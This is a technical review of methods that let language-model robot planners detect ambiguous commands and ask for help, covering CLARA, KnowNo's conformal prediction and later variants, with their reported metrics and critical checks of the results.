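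AUROC is also limited because it compares commands from different scenes. An ambiguous request about breakfast may score higher than a clear one about laundry just because breakfast offers more options. Ivanova and colleagues note that AmbiK's paired tasks allow a stricter comparison.

### CLARA's three tests

Park and colleagues tested the scores on the SaGC commands, in the tabletop simulation and with the handover robot. They used InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), GPT-3.5 and LLaMA, which are now all several generations old. LLaMA had 7 billion parameters in the SaGC test and 30 billion in the tabletop test. The researchers lacked the computing power to run it with the real robot. The table gives the AUROC for each score. The unclear commands in the tabletop test are all ambiguous, while those in SaGC and the handover test also include infeasible ones.

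| Test and model | Entropy | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | CLARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaGC, InstructGPT | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.862 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| SaGC, GPT-3.5 | – | – | – | 0.628 | 0.710 |
| SaGC, LLaMA 7B | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.725 |
| Tabletop, InstructGPT | 0.819 | 0.839 | 0.620 | 0.762 | 0.864 |
| Tabletop, GPT-3.5 | – | – | – | 0.623 | 0.731 |
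| Tabletop, LLaMA 30B | 0.725 | 0.642 | 0.688 | 0.580 | 0.602 |
| Handover, InstructGPT | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.847 | 0.951 | 0.986 |
| Handover, GPT-3.5 | – | – | – | 0.847 | 0.903 |

CLARA has the highest AUROC in all three tests with InstructGPT. With LLaMA, it comes second to length-normalised entropy on SaGC, and in the tabletop test it scores 0.602, which is far below plain entropy's 0.725 and not much better than guessing. Park and colleagues recommend using CLARA with InstructGPT or GPT-3.5.

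The model matters more than the score in some of these comparisons. With InstructGPT on SaGC, the best and worst of the five scores differ by only 0.018. Replacing InstructGPT with GPT-3.5 lowers CLARA's AUROC by 0.160. The effect of dividing by length also depends on the model. It raises the AUROC of entropy from 0.819 to 0.839 with InstructGPT in the tabletop test but lowers it from 0.725 to 0.642 with LLaMA.

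CLARA leads length-normalised entropy by only 0.003 on SaGC, a difference Park and colleagues call minor. Its tabletop lead is larger, at 0.025, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of cases suggests. The 108 clear and 60 ambiguous cases form 6,480 clear-ambiguous pairs, and the lead amounts to about 162 of them. (The stated total of 188 cases leaves some doubt about these counts.) The 60 ambiguous cases come from only four sentence patterns, two of which contain "user wants", a phrase that appears in none of the clear patterns. A score that happens to respond to that phrase would gain many pairs at once.

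The handover test is much smaller, with six clear commands and 12 unclear ones, so there are 72 pairs of a clear and an unclear command. CLARA's AUROC of 0.986 means that it ranked 71 pairs correctly, one more than length-normalised entropy (0.972). Plain entropy ranked 69 correctly, lexical similarity 68.5 (with at least one tie, which counts as half) and semantic entropy 61.

Park and colleagues give the lead as 0.018 in the text but 0.014 in their table, which is one pair in 72. The larger figure can't be right, because with 72 pairs the AUROC can change only in steps of 1/72, or half that with ties. A slightly different score for one command could have removed the lead, so the handover result is no reason to prefer CLARA to length-normalised entropy. The margin of error on these AUROC values must also be wide.

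Semantic entropy does surprisingly badly, given that it clearly outperformed plain entropy in question answering. It scores higher than plain entropy in only one of the table's five comparisons, by 0.001, and scores 0.199 lower in the tabletop test with InstructGPT. This is probably because robot planners write short instructions in a fixed format. Grouping answers by meaning helps little when there are few paraphrases to merge, and a small model trained on ordinary sentences can still make mistakes when grouping instructions like "robot.pick(yellow block)".

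The most consistent result is that CLARA scores higher than lexical similarity, the other score that needs no token probabilities. It does so in all eight rows, by between 0.018 and 0.108. That is a good reason for developers who have access only to a model's text to choose CLARA's approach over ordinary repeated sampling. The tests give no general reason to generate 15 samples when token probabilities are available, since a single output with length-normalised entropy did about as well on SaGC and better with the smaller LLaMA.

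### Which part of CLARA helps

Park and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using InstructGPT. On SaGC, the AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.861 without the words about ambiguity and to 0.852 without context sampling. In the tabletop test, it fell from 0.864 to 0.801 and 0.762 respectively. Both parts seem to help, and the larger drops in the tabletop test suggest that they help more there. (The text gives one of the SaGC drops as 0.09, ten times the 0.009 in the table.)

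Without the short phrase about ambiguity in its prompt, CLARA would have lost its lead over length-normalised entropy in both tests and scored below plain entropy in the tabletop test. The phrase therefore accounts for a good part of CLARA's advantage. A developer could also add it to the prompt when computing entropy, but the ablations don't show whether entropy would improve as much.

The results without context sampling are identical to those for lexical similarity, 0.852 on SaGC and 0.762 in the tabletop test. Two different methods are unlikely to match to three decimal places on both tests by chance, so Park and colleagues probably used the same runs for both. If so, the full method may differ from those runs in the words about ambiguity or the way of measuring distance, as well as in the shuffled prompts. The drop of 0.102 in the tabletop test is then a fair estimate of CLARA's advantage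 over the baseline, but not of what shuffling alone contributes.

### Comparisons with newer models

Later studies have tested similar scores with newer models, though usually against a different target. *GraphACM* (2026) uses AUROC to compare how well scores predict the task's outcome instead of the command's label. It tests them using GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 in ALFWorld, WebShop (a shopping simulation) and AppWorld (where agents operate everyday apps). The paper counts a task as a success if at least half of ten attempts succeed.

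The best measure again depended on the environment. Measures based on counting different outcomes, including a version of semantic entropy, did relatively well on ALFWorld and WebShop but were close to chance on AppWorld. Measures that compare sequences of actions did best overall on AppWorld, but their results varied widely on ALFWorld. The paper's own measure, also based on the consistency of actions, had the highest average AUROC, at 0.811. The model's stated confidence was second, at 0.769, and the best of the other consistency measures reached 0.729.

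CLARA's AUROC comparison omits stated confidence, which has become a common baseline. Yin and colleagues include several versions of it among the eight baselines for their robot-planning score. It requires only one answer and no token probabilities, so it is a direct alternative to CLARA for closed models. Its weakness is the overconfidence that Shorinwa and colleagues describe. In one of their examples, a model gives a wrong figure for the lowest temperature recorded in Antarctica, with a stated confidence of 100%.

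Scores based on token probabilities also vary across tasks. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports AUROC values between 0.26 and 0.59 for length-normalised entropy on four language tasks with Llama-2-13B-Chat, an older model. At 0.26, the score usually ranked the outputs in the wrong order. None of these tasks involved a robot, but the result is a reason not to choose a score based on its performance on a single dataset.

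Derner's experiments are closer to CLARA's because they use robot commands labeled clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Derner asked each model to classify a command ten times and treated the answers as votes. All ten votes were the same for 74% to 98% of the household commands used for calibration, depending on the model and whether it used a reasoning step.

Such agreement is a problem for any score that measures only disagreement, because every unanimous set of answers scores zero. If 90% of clear commands and 80% of unclear ones scored zero, most pairs would tie and the AUROC could not exceed 0.56. Derner's votes avoid part of this problem because their content also matters, so ten votes for "ambiguous" are informative. CLARA's score uses only the differences between the planner's choices and ignores which action the planner chose.

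Park and colleagues introduced context sampling to prevent this kind of uniformity, and it might still do so with current models. Derner's test doesn't settle the question, because the ten votes on each command came from the same prompt, without shuffled examples, and the models classified commands instead of choosing actions. A useful test would be to run CLARA's 15 samples on the same commands and count how many sets are unanimous.

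Derner compares the sources of confidence by the penalties for the decisions they lead to. A needless question about a clear command adds 1 point, for example, and carrying out an unsafe command adds 20. On the household test commands, the average penalty per command was 0.372 with the ten votes alone and 0.393 with a single answer in which the model stated its probabilities. In the tests with other robots and homes, the single answer had a lower average penalty than the votes. This was partly due to the decision rule, since applying another rule to the same votes removed most of the extra penalty.

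The household cost fell to 0.277 when the votes were combined with one more answer, in which the model graded the command for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. The grades alone gave a cost of 0.494. They helped most where the votes were least informative. Gemma 4 without reasoning voted unanimously on 98% of the calibration commands, and removing the grades raised its cost in two new robot settings from 0.028 to 0.254. Asking a model directly about a command can therefore provide information that is missing from the variation in its answers.

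## Planners that return a set of options, and their baselines

KnowNo returns a prediction set containing the alternatives the robot should ask about. An uncertainty score alone can stop the robot but doesn't identify those alternatives. KnowNo sets its threshold so that the set includes the right action at a rate the user chooses in advance.

### Five lettered options

Ren and colleagues prompt the model twice. The first prompt contains the scene, the command and worked examples from other scenes, and the model replies with four different next steps. For "Put the Coke in the drawer please", it suggested picking up the Coke, putting it in the top drawer, putting it in the bottom drawer, and picking up a Pepsi. The software adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the five options, in case the model is biased towards certain letters. In the second prompt, the researchers ask for the letter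 of the correct option, and the software reads the probability the model assigns to each letter from A to E.

Using a single letter avoids penalizing longer steps, because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to fall with length. When Ren and colleagues calibrated on sentence probabilities instead, the help rate (the share of commands on which the robot asks a person) rose in all three settings of the tabletop simulation, from 18% to 32% in the attribute setting, from 69% to 82% in the spatial setting, and from 79% to 100% in the numeric setting, where the options differ most in length. Correcting the sentence probabilities for length did not lower the help rate, so the multiple-choice format probably also gets more accurate probabilities from the model.

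### Setting the threshold

KnowNo removes options using *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold from labelled calibration examples so that the returned set contains the correct option at a chosen rate. A person marks the correct option in each example, and the software computes a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave that option. In one example, a person with an apple and a dirty sponge nearby says, "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" The correct option is to put the apple in the compost bin. The model gives this option a probability of 0.56, so the nonconformity score is 0.44.

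Suppose there are 19 labelled examples and the user allows the set to miss the right action 15% of the time. The rule is to sort the N scores and take the one at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the allowed error and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 20 × 0.85, or the 17th smallest score. If it is 0.79, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.79 = 0.21.

If the new command comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Setting the threshold at the 17th score therefore gives a 17/20, or 85%, chance that the set includes the right action. The rule needs at least six examples for a 15% error rate and at least 99 for 1%. With fewer, only a set containing every option is guaranteed to meet the error rate.

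In Ren and colleagues' example with the two bowls and the microwave, the model gives a score of 0.44 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal one. It gives 0.08 to putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin and 0.03 to putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin. Only the first two options exceed the threshold of 0.21, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?"

If the probabilities had been uniform, at 0.20 for each letter, no option would have reached 0.21 and the set would have been empty. KnowNo asks for help unless exactly one option remains, so the robot would still have stopped, but it would have had no options to offer the person.

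### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for a new command is

P(right action ∈ prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε

and it holds however poor the model's probabilities are. A model that guesses produces high nonconformity scores, which lower the threshold and enlarge the sets, so the robot asks about nearly everything. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes this as bounding the risk of task failure without verifying individual actions.

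The rate is an average over commands. If 70% of commands are clear and the robot gets all of them right, it can fail on half of the ambiguous ones and still reach 85%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantee is marginal in this sense, and that it requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. The guarantee therefore does not extend to a household whose commands differ from the calibration examples.

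It is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a developer normally has only one. With 400 examples and 15% allowed error, the true coverage of a particular threshold varies according to a Beta distribution with parameters 341 and 60. Its mean is 85%, but in the unluckiest 1% of calibration sets the coverage is below about 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore choose a stricter error level ε̂ for the calibration itself, such that

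Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v) ≥ 1 − ε, with v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋

Here Beta⁻¹ is the value below which a fraction δ of the distribution lies, and δ is 0.01. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the calibration can allow only about 11% error. The threshold then meets the target for 99% of calibration sets, but its average coverage is about 89%, so the robot asks for help somewhat more often than the target alone would require. Labelling 400 examples took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

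A set that contains the right action guarantees a completed task only if the earlier assumptions about the object descriptions, the person's answers and the robot's movements hold. The proof assumes a truthful helper, who picks the right action whenever it is in the set. If the person misreads the question or impatiently picks the first option, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Plans with several steps

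A robot that sorts three pieces of food makes at least three decisions. If each decision had 85% coverage and the errors were independent, coverage for the whole task would be only about 61%. The decisions also depend on one another, because each action changes what the robot sees next, so a developer can't simply treat them as separate examples.

KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences and scores each one by its worst step, the one where the right action has the lowest probability. If the model gives the right actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.70, the sequence's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. All three right actions stay in their sets if the probability threshold is 0.30 or lower, and at least one drops out if it is higher. Covering the sequence is therefore the same as covering its worst step, and the robot can apply the threshold one step at a time without knowing what comes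 later. However, difficult steps lower the threshold for easy ones too, so the robot asks extra questions.

When a command has several acceptable answers, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the one to which the model gives the highest probability. For the guarantee to hold over several steps, the person must choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest. For example, someone who would be happy with either Coke or Sprite should take whichever the robot lists first.

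KnowNo's sets are also the smallest possible on average, if the model's probabilities are accurate. Smaller sets don't necessarily minimize the number of questions, however. Two sets of two options lead to two questions, while a set of one and a set of three have the same average size but lead to only one. A person at home would presumably prefer the single question, and the researchers name reducing the number of questions as future work.

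### The five baselines

Ren and colleagues compare KnowNo with five simpler methods, and several of them recur in later papers.

*Simple Set* uses the same letter probabilities but adds options to the set, from the most probable down, until their total probability exceeds the target. In the bowl example, a 90% target requires the options with probabilities 0.44, 0.41 and 0.08, so the person also has to consider throwing the plastic bowl into the recycling. Simple Set can also ask for help when one option is much more probable than the others. If the best option has a probability of 0.80 and no other has more than 0.08, Simple Set with an 85% target still has to include a second option, whereas KnowNo with a threshold of 0.21 would act without asking.

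*Ensemble Set* builds its set of options in the same way but uses votes instead of probabilities. The model answers 20 times, each time with a different random selection of worked examples in the prompt, much as in CLARA's context sampling. This takes 20 times as much computation, and the model sees more examples than under KnowNo.

*Prompt Set* has the model write the set itself, for example "A, C". *Binary* has the model write one action and then label it "Certain" or "Uncertain", so the person gets no list of alternatives. *No Help* always carries out the most probable option. The user can't set a target for any of the three, and each produces a single success rate and a single help rate.

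Comparing help rates is only fair if the methods succeed equally often, because a robot can nearly always raise its success rate by asking for help more. Simple Set's actual success rate can differ from its target, since the probabilities it adds up may be wrong. In the food-sorting test, with the target set to 75%, the robot asked for help at 87% of steps. The researchers therefore lowered the target to 58%, the level at which Simple Set chose right plans as often as KnowNo in simulation. In the kitchen, they lowered it from 85% to 76%.

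Finding the 58% setting requires labelled answers, just as conformal prediction does, so the tuned Simple Set is in effect also calibrated. Any remaining difference in the amount of help they need comes from how the two methods choose options. The hardware tests therefore can't measure how much calibration benefits a developer who would otherwise have used the raw probabilities.

### KnowNo's results

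The tabletop simulation tests the calibration more directly. Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials per method in each of the three settings, using PaLM-2L, a Google language model, and a target of 85%. KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. Simple Set and Ensemble Set did not reach it consistently, and the methods without an adjustable target were further off. Prompt Set completed only 35% of the tasks in the spatial setting.

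When the researchers varied the target, KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set for the same success, by as much as 24% at some success levels in the more ambiguous settings. Ensemble Set did well at low targets but stopped improving at higher ones, because in some scenarios all 20 votes went to wrong options, and an option needs at least one vote to enter the set. Binary was competitive at some success levels even though it needs no labelled calibration set.

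The robot tests compare KnowNo with the tuned Simple Set and No Help. In the table, plan success means the planner chose the right actions, with help when it asked for it. Task success means the robot also carried them out. The help rate is per step for food sorting and per command for the kitchen.

| Test | Method | Target | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
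| Food sorting | KnowNo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 0.58 |
| Food sorting | Simple Set | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.04 | 0.72 |
| Food sorting | No Help | – | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen | No Help | – | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |

KnowNo's help rate is 14 percentage points lower than Simple Set's in both tests, but the person at the sorting table might not have noticed much difference. In the sorting test, a UR5 robot arm did 50 trials with each method and asked at least one question in 92% of the trials under KnowNo and in all of them under Simple Set. Some questions were unavoidable because the prompt left out most of the person's preferences.

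In the kitchen, KnowNo met its 85% target for plans, with 87% succeeding, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The mobile robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the gap (0.87 × 0.86 is about 0.75). The guarantee covers only the plan, so 85% overstates the chance that the robot will get the bowl into the microwave.

Every command in the two-arm test was ambiguous. With a target of 85%, the planner chose correctly 84% of the time and asked for help 92% of the time. In ten trials on the real robot, it succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times.

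Ren and colleagues also repeated the kitchen planning with GPT-3.5, without the robot. This model had a strong bias towards the letters D and E and against A and B, which shuffling the options can't remove. Its plan success was still 87%, the same as PaLM-2L's, but only because its help rate was higher, at 86% compared with 67%. A bad planner can therefore meet the target as well as a good one, and the difference between them appears in the help rate, which the guarantee doesn't limit.

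### Weighting options by feasibility

KnowNo takes the model's probabilities as they are. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*, try to improve them before applying the threshold. In 2025 they revised the paper under the title *LBAP* and described the method in terms of Bayesian inference. It multiplies the probability of each option by a feasibility score:

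p(y) = p*(y) · a(y)

Here p* is the letter probability, as in KnowNo, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how feasible the action is in the scene.

There are three ways to compute a. The simplest gives 1 if every object named in the option is on the scene's object list, and 0 otherwise, which removes objects the model has made up. The second averages an image model's probabilities that those objects are present. In the third, the language model is given the action and the scene and is asked whether the action is "possible and safe", and a is the probability of the answer "True".

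If that probability were 0.9 for the plastic bowl in the microwave and 0.1 for the metal one, the weighted scores would be about 0.40 and 0.04. Only the plastic bowl would pass a threshold of 0.21, so the robot would act without asking. Liang and colleagues label this command unambiguous, so they would count that as correct.

Mullen and Manocha tested the method with GPT-4 on KnowNo's tabletop and kitchen tasks. They plotted the success rate against the help rate for many thresholds from 0.0000001 to 0.7, without calibrating one. In the simulation, the version based on the object list needed help on 8.9% of commands at a success rate of 60%, compared with 30.1% for KnowNo. In the kitchen, the best version, which combined the object list with the safety question, needed help on 42% of commands at a success rate of 70%, compared with 63% for KnowNo.

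These success rates are lower than most people would accept from a household robot. The differences are smaller when measured by the area under the whole curve, where a larger area means more success for the same help. The areas are 0.780 versus 0.699 in the simulation and 0.72 versus 0.67 in the kitchen. In the simulation, Binary had a success rate of 77% and came close to LBAP at that rate. The way questions are counted may also lower the reported help rates. The robot is supposed to ask whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one option, but the metric counts a question only if the set contains more than one, so empty sets don't add to either method's help rate.

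The kitchen robot was a TurtleBot with no arm, so a person put the object in its basket after it drove there. A trial counted as a success if the robot had indicated the right action and stopped within a metre of its target, facing it. These results therefore concern choosing actions and navigating. In 20 further scenarios, an image model supplied the object list, and in four of them it listed objects that weren't there. The image-based feasibility score was very useful for screening these out, although 20 scenarios are too few to give a reliable rate.

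While rebuilding the simulation, Mullen and Manocha learned from the KnowNo team that the original prompts used different worked examples for each setting, matched to its kind of ambiguity. These examples gave the planner a hint about whether to expect vague numbers or vague directions. Mullen and Manocha used one prompt for all three settings, which is closer to what a robot would face, since people don't say in advance how their instructions will be ambiguous.

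### Why large sets succeed

All these planners succeed if the set contains the intended action, a definition that Liang and colleagues consider too generous. A set containing every option always succeeds, even if the only correct one is "an option not listed here".

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, give an extreme example. They used Gemma3-1B, a small language model, to guide an agent around a simulated one-room grid with commands such as "pick up the yellow ball". Each step had six possible actions, and the target was 95%. Before any additional training, the model was confident and wrong so often that the calibrated sets contained all six actions at every step. A person therefore had to choose every action, so the help rate and the success rate were both 100%.

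The paper proposes a training method that takes the threshold into account. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right action. The new method adds a penalty when the right action is already in the set but a rival is also above the threshold, so the model first learns to include the right action and then to exclude rivals. Ordinary training alone reduced the help rate to 12.7% of steps, and the penalty reduced it further, to 9.7%. The share of missions completed without any question rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. Both methods had a success rate of 98.7%, well above the target, so some of the remaining questions were probably unnecessary.

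The commands in this test are clear, so every question the robot asks reflects a weakness of the model, and a falling help rate is an improvement. A falling help rate is harder to interpret on KnowNo's tasks because the robot should ask about some commands, and neither the success rate nor the help rate measures whether it asked about the right ones.

A small set can also succeed by luck. Ren and colleagues print seven kitchen scenarios in which KnowNo acted correctly on its own while Simple Set asked for help. In one, a Sprite and a Coke are on the counter, there are two drawers, and a person says "Put the soda in the drawer." KnowNo's set contained only putting the Coke in the top drawer. That happened to be the intended action, so the trial counts as a success without help. The researchers attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. In two of the other scenarios, the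 command also fits more than one object, but only one is labelled correct. All seven scenarios are successes, so they can't show how often such guesses fail, but they do show that KnowNo sometimes acts alone when it should have asked for help.

Yuan and colleagues change the calibration to prevent such guesses. KnowNo needs only the most probable acceptable option to be in the set, while their method needs all the acceptable options to be there. Suppose either Coke or Sprite fits the command, and their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. KnowNo's calibration records 0.6, while theirs records 0.2. Recording the lower number reduces the threshold, so both drinks are more likely to stay in the set and the robot is more likely to ask which one the person wants, which is a nuisance if they have no preference.

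Their options are also different, because they are actual movements proposed by a robot policy. A learned model predicts what each movement would lead to, and a vision-language model compares descriptions of these outcomes with the command. The last option is "none of the above". If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out, and if several options remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a correction of the movement itself, so the method relies less on KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it selects. In ambiguous scenarios, this method improved on uncalibrated selection by 30%.

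### Teams of robots

Planning for several robots at once makes the list of options much longer. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) considers household robots that can each take 28 actions, such as going to the fridge or grabbing an apple. If a planner treats the team as one robot, two robots have 784 joint actions and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹.

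Having the model write four joint options, as KnowNo does, avoids the long list, but with several robots often none of the options is valid. The options written by GPT-3.5 included a valid one at 95% of planning steps with one robot, 48% with three and 20% with ten. Asking for ten options instead of four made no difference with three robots.

The paper's method, S-ATLAS, has the robots choose in turn. Each robot sees the earlier choices, gets a probability for each of its 28 actions and forms its own prediction set, so a person can tell which robot needs help. For calibration, S-ATLAS treats all the robots' decisions as one sequence and uses KnowNo's worst-step rule.

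In 110 simulated missions with GPT-3.5 and teams of up to 15 robots, the success rate was 94.6% for a target of 90% and 96.6% for a target of 95%. The robots asked for help with 4.4% of decisions at the 90% target and 8.1% at the 95% target. With Llama 2 7B, a weaker model, these help rates rose to 25% and 40%. Each threshold came from only 30 calibration sequences. At the 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 nonconformity scores, so a single unusual mission determines how often the robots ask for help.

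The comparison with a planner that chooses joint actions was feasible only for two robots. With Llama 3 8B and a 90% target, S-ATLAS needed help with 8% of decisions and took 4 minutes per plan, while the joint planner needed help with 30% and took 24 minutes. This advantage combines the benefits of using shorter lists of options and having the robots decide in turn.

S-ATLAS can also have the robots choose again in a different order before asking a person for help. In two of five trial scenarios, this left every robot with a single option. The success-rate experiments did not use this step, which makes them easier to interpret, because retrying until all the sets are small could favour orders in which a robot is confidently wrong.

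### Later uses of prediction sets

Two navigation papers from autumn 2026 apply the same statistics to robots that search for objects in unfamiliar buildings. *CPNav* (2026) forms prediction sets from the scores a vision-language model gives to possible movements, and uses them to choose where the robot goes. *CovNav* (2026) uses prediction sets to decide whether the planner answers directly or reasons for longer. The robot therefore need not ask a person a question when the set is large, which suits a search for a mug because the person who asked for it may not know where it is either.

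KnowNo is now used as a baseline, but the procedures given that name can differ considerably. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) tests it on finding the object that a phrase refers to in an image, using confidence levels the model states in words instead of letter probabilities. This version discards objects with zero confidence and calibrates on the top five of those left. Because the model gave many objects little or no confidence, a good part of each set was effectively random, and KnowNo found the right objects only slightly more often than a method that asked at random. The result is a reason to be cautious about stated confidence, but it is weak evidence about KnowNo as Ren and colleagues designed it. Many developers have to make the same substitution, since most of the current model configurations in Derner's tests returned no usable token probabilities.

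## Measuring whether the robot asks at the right time

If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite and an apple, the robot still does well on both success rate and help rate. Liang and colleagues designed new metrics to catch such cases. The metrics cover three errors: the robot is uncertain about a clear command, it is certain but wrong, or it correctly stops to ask about an ambiguous command but asks the wrong question.

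### Eight metrics on six commands

The table shows a hypothetical robot's answers to six commands of the kinds Liang and colleagues use. An option is valid if it fits the request and is safe.

| Command and choices | Label | Valid options | Robot's set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me a Coke" (Coke, Sprite, apple) | Clear | Coke | Coke | Acts correctly |
| "Bring me that soda" (Coke, Sprite, apple) | Ambiguous | Coke, Sprite (wanted) | Coke, Sprite, apple | Asks, with a wrong option |
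| "Place the bowl in the microwave" (metal, plastic) | Clear | Plastic | Plastic, metal | Asks needlessly |
| "Put the Coke in the drawer" (top, bottom) | Ambiguous | Top, bottom (wanted) | Top | Acts wrongly |
| "Place the tray in the oven" (metal, plastic) | Clear | Metal | Plastic | Acts wrongly and unsafely |
| "Please bake some cookies for me" (glass, metal, plastic tray) | Ambiguous | Glass (wanted), metal | Glass, metal | Asks correctly |

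These answers give the following scores.

| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of all sets that contain the wanted option | 4/6 |
| Help rate | Share of all sets with more than one option | 3/6 |
| Over-ask rate | Share of clear commands on which the robot is uncertain | 1/3 |
| Overstep rate | Share of wrong choices among the commands on which the robot is certain | 2/3 |
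| Exact set rate | Share of all sets that match the valid options exactly | 2/6 |
| Non-compliant contamination rate | Share of all sets with an option that doesn't fit the instruction | 1/6 |
| Unsafe contamination rate | Share of all sets with an unsafe option | 2/6 |
| Unsafe rate | Share of all commands on which the robot is certain of an unsafe action | 1/6 |

The robot asked about only two of the three ambiguous commands, and its third question was about a clear one. Its help rate still looks ideal, because half of the commands are ambiguous and it asked about half.

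The metal bowl counts as unsafe but compliant, because it fits the words of the command. Liang and colleagues seem to distinguish the two kinds of contamination this way. In their test on safety-critical scenarios, 64% of KnowNo's sets contained an unsafe option and 28% contained a non-compliant one.

The over-ask and overstep rates need to be read together, because a robot can bring the first to zero by never asking and the second to zero by always asking. The overstep rate is also unstable when a robot is rarely certain. When Liang and colleagues ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5, it asked on 94% of 200 tasks, so its overstep rate of 27.3% represents about three mistakes in the dozen or so tasks where it didn't ask.

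It is unclear whether a lucky guess counts as an overstep. If the person had wanted the top drawer, the robot in the example would have succeeded without asking. The formula counts cases where the robot is "certain but wrong", but the written definition also mentions overconfident options. The results suggest that lucky guesses do count, since a baseline had about 11 oversteps on one set of tasks although its sets missed the person's intent only six times. Counting them seems right, because the robot had no way to know which drawer the person meant.

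None of the eight metrics measures what the robot does with the answer to its question. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a planner that asks for clarification before it plans. On ten ambiguous tasks, it reached the goal eight times with real answers from users and once with a fixed automatic reply. Ten tasks are very few, but a test that gives every question the same automatic reply could make a good planner look bad.

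### Introspective planning

Liang and colleagues used the metrics to test their own method, introspective planning, which gives the language model examples of how to reason about uncertainty. They start with 400 tasks for which people have marked every valid option. For each task, the model proposes several next steps, is told which are valid and writes an explanation of why. The software stores these explanations. For each new command, it finds the three stored commands closest in meaning and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then proposes options for the new command and reasons about each.

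The final set can come from direct prediction or conformal prediction. In direct prediction, the model lists the options it considers valid. In conformal prediction, the software chooses the options as KnowNo does, but only after the model has written out its reasoning.

Liang and colleagues compared the method with KnowNo, Prompt Set and a version of Prompt Set that adds *chain of thought* (CoT), in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Retrieval-Q-CoT also retrieves stored reasoning for similar commands, but the model wrote that reasoning without seeing the right answers. Auto-CoT clusters such examples to select a varied set.

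The table gives the results with GPT-4 on the 200 test tasks of Safe Mobile Manipulation, in percent. The target success rate for the two conformal methods was 85%.

| Method | Success | Help | Over-ask | Overstep | Exact set | Non-compliant | Unsafe option | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 | 51.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt Set | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
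| Prompt Set with CoT | 87.5 | 67.0 | 10.3 | 30.8 | 79.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 88.0 | 65.0 | 2.6 | 26.1 | 81.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Auto-CoT | 85.5 | 62.5 | 1.3 | 37.3 | 77.5 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 | 27.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

KnowNo's success rate was within half a percentage point of its target, consistent with its guarantee, but it asked for help on about half of the clear tasks. With GPT-3.5, its success rate was the same, 84.5%, but its over-ask rate rose to 88.5%.

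Introspective planning reduced the over-ask rate to 6.4% with the same conformal procedure and target. The written reasoning raises the probability the model gives to the right option in the calibration examples. Conformal prediction can then set a higher probability threshold for keeping an option, which removes more of the irrelevant ones.

If 78 of the 200 tasks were clear, the over-ask percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks. On that count, KnowNo asked needlessly on 40 clear tasks, the conformal version of introspective planning on five, Prompt Set on three and direct prediction on none. The difference between KnowNo and the others is far too large to be chance. The difference between Prompt Set and direct prediction could be chance, because a planner that asks needlessly on nearly 4% of clear commands could still complete 78 of them without a needless question.

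The reported counts are also inconsistent. If 78 of the 200 tasks were clear, 122 were not. Direct prediction reportedly asked on none of the clear tasks, so it could have asked on at most 122, yet its help rate of 67.5% amounts to 135. Liang and colleagues must have counted questions differently for the help rate and the over-ask rate, or made an error in one of them. This is another reason to ignore gaps of a few tasks.

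Their results on the original kitchen tasks, also with GPT-4, don't have this problem. The percentages imply that 63 of those tasks were clear. KnowNo asked for help on 30 of them, Prompt Set on seven, and each version of introspective planning on two. Auto-CoT asked on 15, after asking on just one clear task in the safety test. The ranking of the prompting methods therefore changed between the two tests, but KnowNo asked needlessly far more often than any of them in both.

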